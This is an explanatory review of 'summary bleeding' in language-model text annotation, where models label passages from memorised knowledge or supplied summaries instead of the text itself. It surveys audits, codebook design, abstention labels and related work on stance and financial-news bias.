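# Summary bleeding in language-model annotation and how to detect it

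## What summary bleeding is

Summary bleeding is an error in which a language model, asked to label or describe a passage, relies on information that the passage does not contain. The information may come from the model's training or from elsewhere in the prompt, such as a summary of the whole book. The error is easy to miss because the model's answer is often true.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna this text: "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." They asked for the person's occupation, among other things, and instructed the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot determine" if that was not enough. The model chose "entertainment". That is true of Sheryl Crow the American singer, but liking walks and keeping a vegetable garden is no evidence of anyone's occupation, so the correct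 label was "cannot determine". In its reasoning, the model wrote that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer", although the text does not identify her as one.

### Annotation and its vocabulary

Annotating a text means labeling it under fixed rules so that researchers can count and compare what many texts contain. A label might record the occupation mentioned in a biography or the stance of a social media post. Trained coders and paid crowd workers used to do this work. Language models now do much of it, and on many classification tasks they match or outperform crowd workers.

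Researchers use language models to annotate text because models can label far more of it than people can. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied how much storytelling there is in the web text that developers use to train models. They defined eleven features, such as how far a passage presents events through one character's eyes, and labelled 400 three-sentence passages by hand. Calibrating the human judgements took several months. They then had Google's Gemma 4 model label 25,000 passages, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over about 13 million passages. If the model makes a systematic error in its labels, the classifier can learn that error and repeat it throughout the larger dataset.

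Before relying on the models, Johnson and colleagues compared three of them with the human labels. Average agreement on character and setting was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect; pairs of humans had reached 0.75 on character and 0.69 on setting. This comparison is good practice and the usual way to approve a model for annotation, but agreement on a label doesn't show what either the model or the human based it on.

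The target text is the passage to be labeled, and it is the only permitted evidence unless the codebook makes an exception. The codebook is the written rules that define each label and what counts as evidence for it. When a language model does the labeling, these rules usually go in the prompt. For example, Johnson and colleagues told their models to rate character features "in the text as written, not what can be inferred about the content".

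Supplied context is material in the prompt other than the target text, such as a plot summary, neighbouring passages, a date or worked examples. Model memory, also called parametric knowledge, is what a model has retained from training, such as the outline of Crow's career.

An abstention label is an option like "cannot determine", for when the text does not settle the question. Johnson and colleagues offered "too hard to tell" when they asked which of two events came first, and added in the prompt that "Uncertainty is not a failure". A codebook without such an option forces the error. If every person must have an occupation, the model has to give the gardener one even if the text doesn't. Models can also make the reverse mistake and report information as missing although the passage contains it. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning over given passages, includes a category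 for this.

### Supported by the text, true of the person

Wang and Song's main conceptual point is that whether the target text supports a label is separate from whether the label is true of the person named. A label has what they call evidential validity when the text supports it, whether or not it is true. Combining support and truth gives a table with four cells. In the version below, only the lower-left entry is an answer that a model gave. The other three are made-up examples of the same kind that use Crow's name.

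| | True of the singer | Not true of the singer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | Text: Sheryl Crow sings for a living. Label: entertainment. Valid and accurate. | Text: Sheryl Crow is a plumber in Winnipeg. Label: plumber. Valid, though untrue of the singer. |
| Not supported by the text | Text: Sheryl Crow likes long walks and gardening. Label: entertainment. Invalid, though true. | Text: Sheryl Crow likes long walks and gardening. Label: politician. Invalid and false. |

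The plumber belongs in the "valid" row because the annotator's job is to record what the text contains, even if the text might be mistaken or might concern somebody else with the same name. Wang and Song wrote many such texts on purpose, attaching a famous name to, for example, "a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada".

Most of the harm from summary bleeding comes from labels in the lower-left cell. Wang and Song call such a label a memory shortcut, meaning that the model takes it from memory without support from the target text. The term also covers remembered labels that the text contradicts. When the text held no evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna still assigned an occupation, an age bracket or a country to a famous person 359 times. Of those labels, 354 agreed with Wikidata, the public database that Wang and Song used for the facts. The other five, four occupations and one age bracket,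 belong in the lower-right cell with the imaginary politician.

If a researcher checked those 359 labels against Wikidata, 98.6 per cent would match, even though no text supported any of them. Checking labels against the facts cannot find this error, because the model has supplied facts that the texts do not support.

Checking against human labels is better only if the human coders relied on the text alone. A coder who has heard of Sheryl Crow may well write "entertainment" too, and so agree with the model. Wang and Song add that a random sample for checking will seldom include a text that contains little evidence and is about a famous person. Both points are plausible but unmeasured, as the study tested no human coders. The sampling point also depends on the collection, since such texts may be common in an archive of celebrity news.

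Labels that are true of a person can still distort a study if they don't come from the text. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often newspapers mention the jobs of the people they write about. Each time the model fills in a job from memory, it adds a mention that never occurred, and it does so only for people it recognises. This inflates the count for famous people but not for everyone else, so any comparison between groups that differ in fame becomes unreliable.

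The label is also less certain to be true than the table suggests. Nothing in the garden sentence establishes that this Sheryl Crow is the singer. If she is a dentist with the same name, "entertainment" is false as well as unsupported. A researcher who wants facts about the singer can write a codebook that allows outside knowledge, and the label would not be an error under that codebook.

### Where the extra information comes from

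Information can reach a label from outside the target text by two routes, model memory and supplied context.

A person's name can be enough to make a model fill in details from memory. Of the three models that Wang and Song tested, however, only GPT-5.6 Luna added remembered occupations, ages and countries when the text lacked them. Text other than people's names can also trigger recall. In literary studies, *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) raises the problem of book memorisation, where a model can reproduce passages of a novel. Such a model might correctly name the speaker of a line even when the excerpt does not show who is speaking.

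With supplied context, the researcher puts the outside information in the prompt. For example, a model is asked to label how chapter three of a detective novel portrays the village doctor, and the prompt includes a plot summary to help. The summary reveals that the doctor is the murderer. The chapter shows a kind and rather tired man, but the model labels him "menacing", which it can do from the summary without any memory of the novel.

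Prompts often include context for good reason. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) had models predict how members of an online forum would react to a story posted there. Along with the story, the prompt contained summaries of the forum's purpose and values, the opening post and the conversation so far. Readers bring that background to a post, so the model was supposed to use it. If the task had been to identify what the post itself states, the same prompt would have risked summary bleeding.

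The summaries may also contain details that appear in no source. Mire and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes invented details when it summarised their very short posts. It summarised "just a heads up for fans of the show" as a post about a show airing at a new time in the UK. The instructions had forbidden the model to reply that a text was too short to summarise, and the researchers suspect that this made the problem worse. A later label that placed the post in the UK would be based only on the summary.

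The routes can also combine, because a plot summary may let the model identify the novel and draw on its memory of the rest. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different tests. Removing the summary from the prompt shows what the summary contributed. To test for memory, a researcher can use name masking, which replaces the names in the target text with placeholders so that the model cannot recognise the characters.

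### Over-reading

Over-reading is a different error, in which the target text contains something relevant but the model makes too much of it. In *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues examined 20 biomedical passages that a language model had labelled with biological processes from a standard list. They looked at 104 labels that seemed wrong because the dataset's official answers did not include them, and found that the passages supported 18 of them.

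Liu and colleagues call the most common kind of error context over-generalisation. It accounted for 31 of the 86 real errors, and it occurs when a passage reports one observation but the model labels a whole process that the passage never describes. Another 28 were inferential overreach, where the model adds a causal step of its own. For example, one passage mentions the degeneration of rod cells in the eye, and the model labelled it with apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. Cells can degenerate that way, but the passage does not report that these did.

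The line between over-reading and summary bleeding is not perfectly sharp, since getting from degeneration to apoptosis takes some biology from outside the passage. A practical test is to ask for the evidence span, the exact words in the target text that support the label. The apoptosis label has a span, "rod degeneration", though annotators may disagree about whether it is strong enough. The only candidate for Crow's occupation is her name, which doesn't state what work she does. How much inference a codebook should allow is a separate decision, and it is difficult in cases of over-reading.

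Semantic leakage is closer to over-reading than to summary bleeding, despite the similar name. Beeker, in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, describes research in which GPT-4o continued the words "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". As with Crow, the text gives no evidence about a job. But this man is invented, so the model has no fact about him to recall, and no fact could make its answer true. It guessed the job from an association with the irrelevant word "yellow", whereas "entertainment" was correct for Crow, a real person.

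### Hallucination, attribution and other names

Hallucination is a broad term for output that is false or that its source does not support. Work on summarisation also calls such output "unfaithful". *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chat in which Robert offers to pick up balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. One model's summary says that Robert provides the address. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the source contradicts it. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source does not support, though in the wider use of the term it may be true. Summary bleeding is mostly extrinsic.

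Researchers disagree, however, on how much the heading covers. For *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), annotators marked content that a reader could neither find in the source nor readily infer from it, then looked it up online and sorted it into factual, factual but outdated, and nonfactual. The Crow label would count as extrinsic and factual. The "outdated" class is useful for annotation too, because a model's memory goes out of date, and a job it supplies from memory may be one the person has since left.

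*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries by language models, defines extrinsic content more narrowly, as content that is both unsupported and not factual. The Crow label would not qualify, so a detector built to that definition could miss it. Anyone who uses an existing hallucination detector to check annotations should therefore find out which definition its makers used.

The reviewers' instructions in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) are closer to what annotation needs. Two proofreaders marked new information that relied on external facts or deductions, even when the facts were true, but exempted common knowledge and logical inference. Two sensible reviewers could disagree about whether it is common knowledge that Sheryl Crow is a singer, so a codebook has to settle the matter in advance.

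Attribution is the question of whether an identified source supports a statement that a model has generated. Wang and Song present evidential validity as an extension of attribution from sentences to labels. A model writing sentences can leave out what it cannot support, but a model filling in an annotation form has to enter something in a field such as occupation. Checking labels therefore has to include checking the fields where the right answer is "cannot determine".

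Research mostly describes summary bleeding under other names. The term "memory shortcut" covers only bleeding that comes from the model's memory. *GRACE* uses the category "groundedness violation", which combines injected outside knowledge with fabrication and inference beyond the evidence. A researcher could not tell from a high count in that category whether to mask the names, remove the summary or tighten the rules on inference.

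Work on model "priors" in annotation is often about a different problem from summary bleeding. An article from Caltech on labelling toxic language describes models that have learned a meaning of "toxic" in training, which may not match the definition in the researcher's codebook. Such a model can get the label wrong even when it uses only the target text as evidence.

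## Deciding what the model may use besides the text

A label is a case of summary bleeding only if the codebook excludes the information behind it, so someone has to write down what counts as evidence before testing a model. "Use only the text" is a start, but reading any text requires some outside knowledge, and the instruction doesn't specify which knowledge is allowed.

### A ladder of support

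Support for a label comes in degrees, and four rungs cover most cases. Take this invented passage:

> Marie Curie locked the laboratory at midnight and cycled home along the Seine. Her daughter was already asleep.

| Rung | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Time of leaving: midnight | The word "midnight" |
| Implied by the wording | Parent: yes | "Her daughter", and the meaning of "daughter" |
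| Implied with common knowledge | Country: France | "The Seine", and the fact that the Seine is in France |
| Known only from elsewhere | Native country: Poland | The physicist's biography; nothing in the passage |

A codebook that accepts only explicit statements allows the first label. If it also accepts what the wording implies, the model can label Curie as a parent, and if it accepts common knowledge, the model can label her as being in France. The label about Poland is allowed only if the codebook permits outside knowledge.

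Her occupation is harder. "Scientist" feels obvious, but mostly because of the name. Cleaners and security guards lock laboratories too.

People argue most about the third rung, and builders of fact-checking datasets have had to define it. Annotators for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, could rely only on basic facts that an average English speaker probably knows, such as that Earth is a planet. If they doubted that a fact was that basic, it did not count. The location of the Seine probably qualifies, but "Paris" would not follow from it, since the river also runs through Rouen.

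Annotators for *FEVEROUS* (2021) had to use common sense but not their own world knowledge when checking claims against Wikipedia. In a borderline case from the guidelines, evidence that someone is a goalkeeper and the captain of a team is not enough to support the claim that he is the team's starting goalkeeper. The claim is probably true, since captains usually play, but the evidence doesn't establish it. For the same reason, the fact that a person is locking the laboratory does not support the label "scientist".

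*AVeriTeC* also required annotators to write any common knowledge they used into their justification, even sums like "10-4=6". This is tedious, but it lets a reviewer see the step. A reviewer can accept "The Seine is in France" as a premise, but would see at once that "Marie Curie was a physicist" is a fact from outside the text.

Wang and Song allowed whatever the text "explicitly stated or clearly implied", which in practice reaches the third rung. Some of their texts gave a person's age only through a birth year, so an annotator needs today's date to work it out. Others gave the country only through a geographic reference, so an annotator needs to know some geography.

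### How much background a reader needs

Wang and Song argue that annotators should stay close to the text, because an annotator who adds outside facts is no longer measuring the document. They write that in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, codebooks confine coders to the text. The advantage is that all coders then have the same evidence, whatever else they know.

This is clearly right in *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026), a study of a method for making summaries stick closer to their sources. Iyer and Caragea asked raters to compare pairs of summaries of 50 news articles, judging each summary only against its article and without using general knowledge. The instructions include an article about a girl's accidental death at home and a sample summary that gives her age as three. The summary is unfaithful because the article doesn't mention her age. A rater might remember her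 age from the news, but that has no bearing on whether the summary is faithful.

But even these raters have to make inferences. The instructions accept another summary, which says the girl died after getting stuck in a lift. The article says that she became trapped and, much later, that the council had not installed the lift at the property, but it never connects the two. So a ban on general knowledge can't sensibly rule out inference.

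One argument for allowing background knowledge is that the words alone cannot settle some labels. Suppose a commuter posts, "Another triumph for the 8.15 to Leeds." This is literally praise, but a reader who knows that the railway has cancelled the train three days running will see a complaint. If the task is to label the writer's stance towards the railway, a coder restricted to the text will choose the wrong label or, if cautious, "cannot determine", and a study of complaints will miss the sarcastic ones.

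Readers' responses to a story can depend just as heavily on context. Mire and colleagues describe a story about an older parent who runs an errand to get a drink to share outdoors with their partner. Their model predicted that readers would find the moment peaceful, which is reasonable for the story by itself. But earlier messages in the conversation were about how hard it is to stop people with dementia from driving. Anyone who had read those messages would find the errand alarming.

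Content analysis also leaves more room for context than Wang and Song's description suggests. Krippendorff argues in *Content Analysis* (2004), a standard textbook, that analysing texts "in the contexts of their uses" distinguishes the method from others. Coders interpret material in context but must still code it by instructions they have agreed on (Krippendorff, *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*).

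The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly suit different questions, such as what a post states about a train and what its writer thinks of the railway. Some background is part of the evidence for the second question.

Recognizing irony requires some background, but a model told it may "use context" to catch sarcasm may also use what it remembers about the writer. The best remedy is to specify which background is allowed. For example, a codebook can permit the train's record for that week and forbid anything else about the writer, and the researcher can give that record to every coder and model. This won't always work, since nobody can list in advance every fact that a joke depends on. The researcher may then have to accept a looser rule, but should not claim that the labels measure the text alone.

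### How existing codebooks draw the line

The rule can differ between steps of one project, and even between labels. Mire and colleagues allowed context when predicting readers' responses, then sorted the predictions into categories. One category covers storytellers who want to bond with others over a similar experience. The sorting guidelines warn against assuming this motive "based on outside knowledge" and require a clear signal in the prediction. That seems sensible, because people tell stories to bond so often that a coder could assume the motive almost anywhere.

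Johnson and colleagues drew the line less consistently. Their definition for annotators treats two events as unrelated if nothing in the text "or world knowledge" supports a causal link, so world knowledge can establish one. Their prompt for the models is stricter. For one event to enable another, the dependency "must be traceable in the text". Yet the prompt's example of a direct cause is "She dropped her phone. The screen cracked." Readers have to infer that link from knowing that a phone's screen can crack when it is dropped.

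This matters when the researchers compare models with people. On the order and causes of events, pairs of humans had an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68, while the models had a kappa of 0.56 against the human labels. Some of that gap could come from the difference in wording, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, recommends similar but separately worded instructions for humans and models. The instructions can differ in style and length, but the rule about what evidence to use should be identical in both. Törnberg also recommends that a codebook include clear definitions, sample texts for each category and instructions for ambiguous cases. Many ambiguous cases become obvious only once people start coding, so he advises having humans and the model label a small set, discussing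 the disagreements, revising the instructions and repeating.

### What an abstention label does

As the example of the gardener's occupation showed, a codebook without an abstention label forces the annotator to guess, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the other labels in the dataset.

"No" and "other" are poor substitutes for a "too hard to tell" option. Johnson and colleagues gave annotators that option for the order of two events but not for causes. An annotator who could not tell whether one event caused another had to choose "not related", so the count of unrelated events includes pairs whose connection is unclear from the text.

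A model may not use the label even when it is offered, as GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered labels show. Annotators can also overuse it to avoid difficult cases. One safeguard is to require an explanation, as *AVeriTeC* did by having anyone who chose "not enough information" describe what was missing. A reviewer can easily check an explanation such as "The text mentions no job, employer or training."

### Revising a definition that fails

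When a model's labels disagree with human ones, the codebook may be at fault. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit to check whether it is. They tried it with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on two published codebooks. One sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve event types, including a catch-all "Other". The other sorts politicians' statements about European Council summits by whether they claim credit, share credit, shift blame or are merely descriptive.

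The audit starts with scores for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Tai and Li pick out the label with the lowest F1, or the one with the widest gap between precision and recall, and look at which labels the model confuses it with. Then they read five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook and choose among four explanations:

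- the model failed to apply a clear rule
- the human label is wrong or inconsistent
- the written rule is unclear or contradicts itself
- the codebook would need a new rule that its concept does not settle

Only an unclear or contradictory rule leads to rewording. They test the new wording on documents they have set aside.

The model did worst on the "Other" category in the Pakistan codebook. It labelled 42 per cent of the true "Other" reports correctly and called 30 per cent of them assassinations. The codebook's definition of assassination partly caused this, because the label applied whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". A report of such a body may give no sign that the killer was after that person in particular, so the model could follow the codebook and still label an intention that the report did not contain.

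| Entry | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Other | Incidents "not easily categorized", or that fit no other label | The report says too little about attacker and target, or the event falls outside every category; not a default when a specific label plausibly applies |
| Assassination | Includes any body with marks of violence | Includes such a body only if the report shows that the killer singled out the victim |
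| Descriptive (summit statements) | Includes statements that Europe "must" or "should" act | Includes such statements only if they credit no specific actor |

On 1,045 new reports, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "Other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, although nobody had edited the riots entry. The gain for assassinations was too small to distinguish from chance, and the average across all twelve labels hardly changed. On the summit statements, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65, while "Descriptive" fell from 0.62 to 0.61. These are modest improvements, and the model still missed almost half of the true "Other" reports.

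Tai and Li did not reword one weak label. Human coders had classed some reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts as attacks on civilians and near-identical ones as attacks on combatants, so no rewording could have matched both classifications.

A revision that helps one model can harm another. Tai and Li wrote a clause about jointly claimed credit to correct a recurring error in Google's Gemma 4. The clause raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average across the four labels by 0.035. Researchers should therefore test new wording on the model they intend to use. Tai and Li roughly estimate the sample size needed by dividing eight by the error's frequency, so an error in 8 per cent of a label's documents requires a sample of about 100 documents with that label.

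A higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the human labels better. Tai and Li caution that a higher score does not make the new rule right. They did not test whether human coders would apply the rule more consistently, or examine outside knowledge as a cause of error. Their revised "Other" category still has a weakness for studying that cause, because it includes both reports that contain too little information and clear events that fit no category, such as injuries from unexploded ordnance. A separate abstention label would distinguish the two.

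### A model codebook entry

The entry below, for an occupation field, allows the first three rungs of the ladder. A project with a different question might allow more or fewer.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Label | **Occupation: science.** The text presents the person as doing scientific work for a living. |
| Permitted evidence | Use the target text only. Count what it states, what its wording implies, and what follows with a basic fact that an average English speaker knows. Quote the words you relied on and write down any such fact. If you doubt that a fact is basic, do not use it. Ignore anything you know about the person named, and any title, summary or date supplied with the text. |
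| Abstention rule | Choose "cannot determine" if the text does not show what work the person does, and note what is missing. Choose "other occupation" only if the text shows an occupation that is not on the list. |
| Borderline case | "Marie Curie locked the laboratory at midnight and cycled home along the Seine." Choose "cannot determine": a cleaner or guard might also lock a laboratory, and the name is not evidence. If the text read "Marie Curie, who earned her living as a chemist, locked the laboratory", choose "science". |

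## How often models label from memory

How often a model labels from memory depends on the model, how well known the people in the texts are, and whether the texts contain the answer. The most direct test is Wang and Song's audit, which produced the Sheryl Crow example. Two of their three models never took an occupation, age or country from memory. The third did so for up to 17 per cent of famous people, but only when the text lacked the information. Studies of political and financial texts suggest that memory is more likely to affect labels that involve judgement, such as stance or sentiment.

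### How the audit worked

Wang and Song started with the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views between October 2025 and October 2026. They removed five entries that were not individuals, such as a duo and a dynasty, which left 995. Most of these people work in film and television, sport, music or politics. Wang and Song took each person's occupation, country of residence, age bracket and gender from Wikidata. The "remembered label" is the one that matches these facts, and a model would give it if it labeled the person from memory.

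Each famous name had up to four control names, 3,906 in all. One kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name suited to the same region and gender. For Sheryl Crow, these might be Sheryl Dalton, Megan Crow, Sheryl Crowe and Laura Bennett.

The famous name and its controls were then placed in identical short texts. Some texts stated facts that matched the famous person, some contradicted those facts outright or through clues, and some gave none of the information that the labels required. Because only the name changed, any consistent difference between the labels for "Sheryl Crow" and "Laura Bennett" must come from the name. The labels for "Sheryl Dalton" and "Megan Crow" show whether part of the name is enough to cause a difference.

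The three models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, each at its medium reasoning setting. The audit gave each model 121,594 different prompts across all its parts in late October 2026.

Before collecting any data, Wang and Song set aside 695 of the 995 people, along with their controls. They looked for patterns in the other 300, wrote down ten predictions for each model, and only then analysed the held-out people. This protects against mistaking a chance pattern for a real one, but not against a quirk of the texts, because both groups used the same templates.

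### Contradicted facts and missing facts

All three models had enough information to label most of the famous people from memory. When the audit first asked about each name on its own, Claude recognised 93 per cent of them, and Gemini and GPT about 99 per cent each. When the models recognised someone, they gave the right occupation at least 91 per cent of the time and the right age bracket at least 97 per cent of the time.

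The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the remembered label for a famous name than for a synthetic one.

| Text | Label | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the remembered fact | All fields | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lacks the information | Occupation | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Lacks the information | Age bracket | 0 | 0 | 14.9 |
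| Lacks the information | Country | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |

When a text described a famous singer as a plumber, every model ignored the singing career. Claude got about 6 per cent of occupations wrong when the text only gave clues to them, but those mistakes were not biased towards the remembered occupation.

When the text lacked the information, GPT often supplied it. GPT never gave a remembered label for a synthetic name, so its figures are also simple rates. It gave the remembered occupation for 17.0 per cent of famous people. Results for the held-out people were similar, at 16.3 points for occupation, 13.8 for age and 6.2 for country. Nearly all of GPT's unsupported labels were true.

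Sharing a first name or surname with a famous person had no effect, and the model gave a remembered label to a name one edit away from a famous one only about 1 per cent of the time. It evidently relied on memory of a particular person rather than the sound of a name.

The zeros for Claude and Gemini are reassuring, but these models may still sometimes label from memory. With no cases in about 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 0.3 per cent, which is small enough to ignore in most studies, provided the texts resemble the ones in the audit.

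### Lasting fame and gender

GPT supplied occupations from memory most often for people who had stayed in the public eye. The rate was 30.7 points for people whose Wikipedia articles drew sustained attention, 18.0 for those with intermittent attention, and 7.3 for those with a single-month spike. The total number of page views mattered less, and its effect could have been due to chance. One plausible reason for the pattern is that people who have been famous for years appear in far more of the model's training text than people who were briefly in the news.

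Profession made a difference too. The rate was 26.5 points for musicians and 23.6 for politicians, but 13.9 for people in film and television.

Wang and Song also report no effect among people whom GPT did not recognise, but there were only 14 of them. At the usual 17 per cent rate, a group that small would show no cases about 7 per cent of the time. The control names are much better evidence that recognition matters.

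The audit treats gender separately because a first name is a clue to gender. A model that labels Laura Bennett as a woman may be relying on the name Laura, not on memory of a person. All three models sometimes did this, although the texts gave no other evidence of gender. For these texts, Claude chose "cannot determine" for 78 per cent of famous names and 83 per cent of synthetic ones. Gemini chose it more often for famous names (98 per cent) than for synthetic ones (91 per cent), and GPT showed no reliable difference.

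A model that never fills in an occupation may still fill in a gender, which is an error unless the codebook accepts a first name as evidence.

### Ratings of job applicants

Models can also bring outside knowledge into a rating, where it is harder to detect. In another part of the audit, the models read short notes about job applicants and rated their suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, "based only on the note". Some notes gave an occupation, age and income, while others included only details like baking bread and adopting a rescue dog.

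With the uninformative notes, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points and GPT's by 0.22. Claude's average did not change, but Claude gave almost everyone a 5.

The Gemini result replicated in the held-out group. The GPT result fell from 0.36 points in the first 300 people to 0.15 in the held-out group, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.14). It may be real, but the audit does not confirm it.

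Gemini's average rating rose from 1.08 for ordinary names to 1.36 for famous ones. The increase sounds larger as a proportion, 26 per cent, because the first average was so low. At least 64 per cent of its ratings for famous names must still have been the minimum of 1. But Gemini never supplied a remembered occupation, so a clean result on factual fields doesn't guarantee a clean result on ratings.

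GPT's ratings also changed when a note mentioned a famous person other than the applicant. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport raised the leadership rating by 0.19 points in uninformative notes and lowered it by 0.25 points in notes with a clear occupation and income.

How often GPT labels from memory depends on the prompt. It gave the remembered occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases in the plain labelling task but only 4.4 per cent in the applicant task, although both sets of texts lacked the information. The applicant task had different wording and more fields to fill in, and the results don't show which mattered. Adding pressure to be accurate raised the rate, and adding a one-sentence warning about namesakes brought it to zero.

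### What the audit leaves open

The texts followed templates and were only a sentence or two long. A real newspaper profile is more likely to state a person's job, but it also contains more clues to who the person is, so the rate on real texts could be higher or lower. Wang and Song ran each prompt only once, so we can't tell whether GPT would fill in the same gaps again. Results might also differ for people who are famous mainly outside the English-speaking world.

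The scoring probably understates GPT's errors. It counts a memory shortcut only if the label exactly matches the one derived from Wikidata, so labeling a singer by a second career that the text doesn't support would not count. This matching rule can't explain the zeros for Claude and Gemini, because both chose "cannot determine" every time the text lacked an occupation, age or country.

### Earlier work on conflicts between text and memory

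Older research gave more reason to worry about contradicted facts. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) studied systems given a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. According to Wang and Song's summary, the systems sometimes answered from memory. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later found that larger language models generally followed the passage if it was coherent.

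The audit's zeros continue that trend, and several factors probably explain the difference from 2021. The early systems predate chat models, which developers train heavily to follow instructions. The audit's prompts instructed its models to use only the text. The texts were also easy to follow, since each described one person, stated their job plainly once, and included nothing that contradicted it. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

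For annotation, the more important difference is whether the text contradicts a remembered fact or leaves it out. The model can copy an answer from a text that calls the singer a plumber, but if the text is only about her garden, the model must either abstain or supply her occupation from memory. A good score on a test of contradicted facts is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle missing ones.

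### Party names in political statements

Annotators labelling stance or sentiment may rely on memory even when the text contains some evidence. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people code 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. They removed the original party names and inserted new ones at random, so the same sentence might be attributed to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party or no party.

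Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They had each model label all five versions of every statement ten times and used the most frequent label.

Party names changed the labels. Compared with giving no party name, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Human coders also reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not to the two centrist parties.

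The models seem to react more strongly than people, though the size of the gap depends on the calculation. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the Greens' name made a "positive" label 22 points more likely for humans and 45.6 points more likely for models. Unlike the 13.9 figure, these estimates adjust for differences between statements, so comparing 13.9 with the human 22 would wrongly suggest that models are less biased.

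Statements that had seemed neutral were the easiest to shift. GPT-4o changed 18 per cent of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative when the Social Democrats' name was added. Human coders changed theirs in both directions at similar rates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to change a positive label to neutral when the Freedom Party's name appeared, even though the wording had supported the positive label. The audit's finding that text overrides memory may therefore apply only to plain facts. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

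As with the sarcastic post about the Leeds train, whether this is an error depends on the research question. The target text names the party but doesn't describe its record on immigration. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' example, "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could mean something quite different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But a researcher testing whether the Freedom Party's language has become milder must keep the party's record out, or the model will label the statements partly by the party's reputation.

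The effect also depends on the topic. On 200 statements about mostly less divisive subjects, the models' labels did not differ between parties. This would fit with models relying on remembered positions, since few people could guess what the Greens and the People's Party each think about a minor administrative reform.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A similar effect appears with the names of news outlets. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), GPT-4o classified the ideology of YouTube videos from their titles, with and without the source. When it had the source, it relabeled some non-political videos to match the outlet's ideology, although the titles showed no political leaning.

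### Company names in financial news

In finance, a model's labels may reflect events that happened after the text was written. Suppose a researcher asks a model to label news from 2019 as good or bad for a company, then checks whether the labels predict the share price. If the training data includes what happened next, the model may be labelling the outcome instead of the news. Economists call this look-ahead bias.

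Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on two sets of headlines from 2015 to 2022, with 129,431 from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters. They had the model label the original headlines and then label them again with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They then simulated buying shares on good news and selling them short on bad news.

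"Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis" distinguishes look-ahead bias from a distraction effect. For example, a headline announcing that Google will report its earnings tomorrow is neither good nor bad news. If a model's training data included the poor earnings that followed, it might label the headline bad, which is look-ahead bias. If the training data showed only that Google did well that year, the model might label the headline good, which is distraction. When the codebook says to label only from the text, both labels are summary bleeding.

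In the period that the training data covers, the masked headlines produced higher returns than the originals, even though the model might remember the outcomes that followed the original headlines. Masking raised the average daily return from 0.251 to 0.310 per cent for the web headlines and from 0.107 to 0.138 per cent for Thomson Reuters, though only the second difference was statistically significant. The paper's text overstates the second difference because it subtracts the standard deviations instead of the averages. Apparently, the model's general knowledge of the companies reduced returns more than any memory of the outcomes raised them. The results for the period after the training data were inconclusive.

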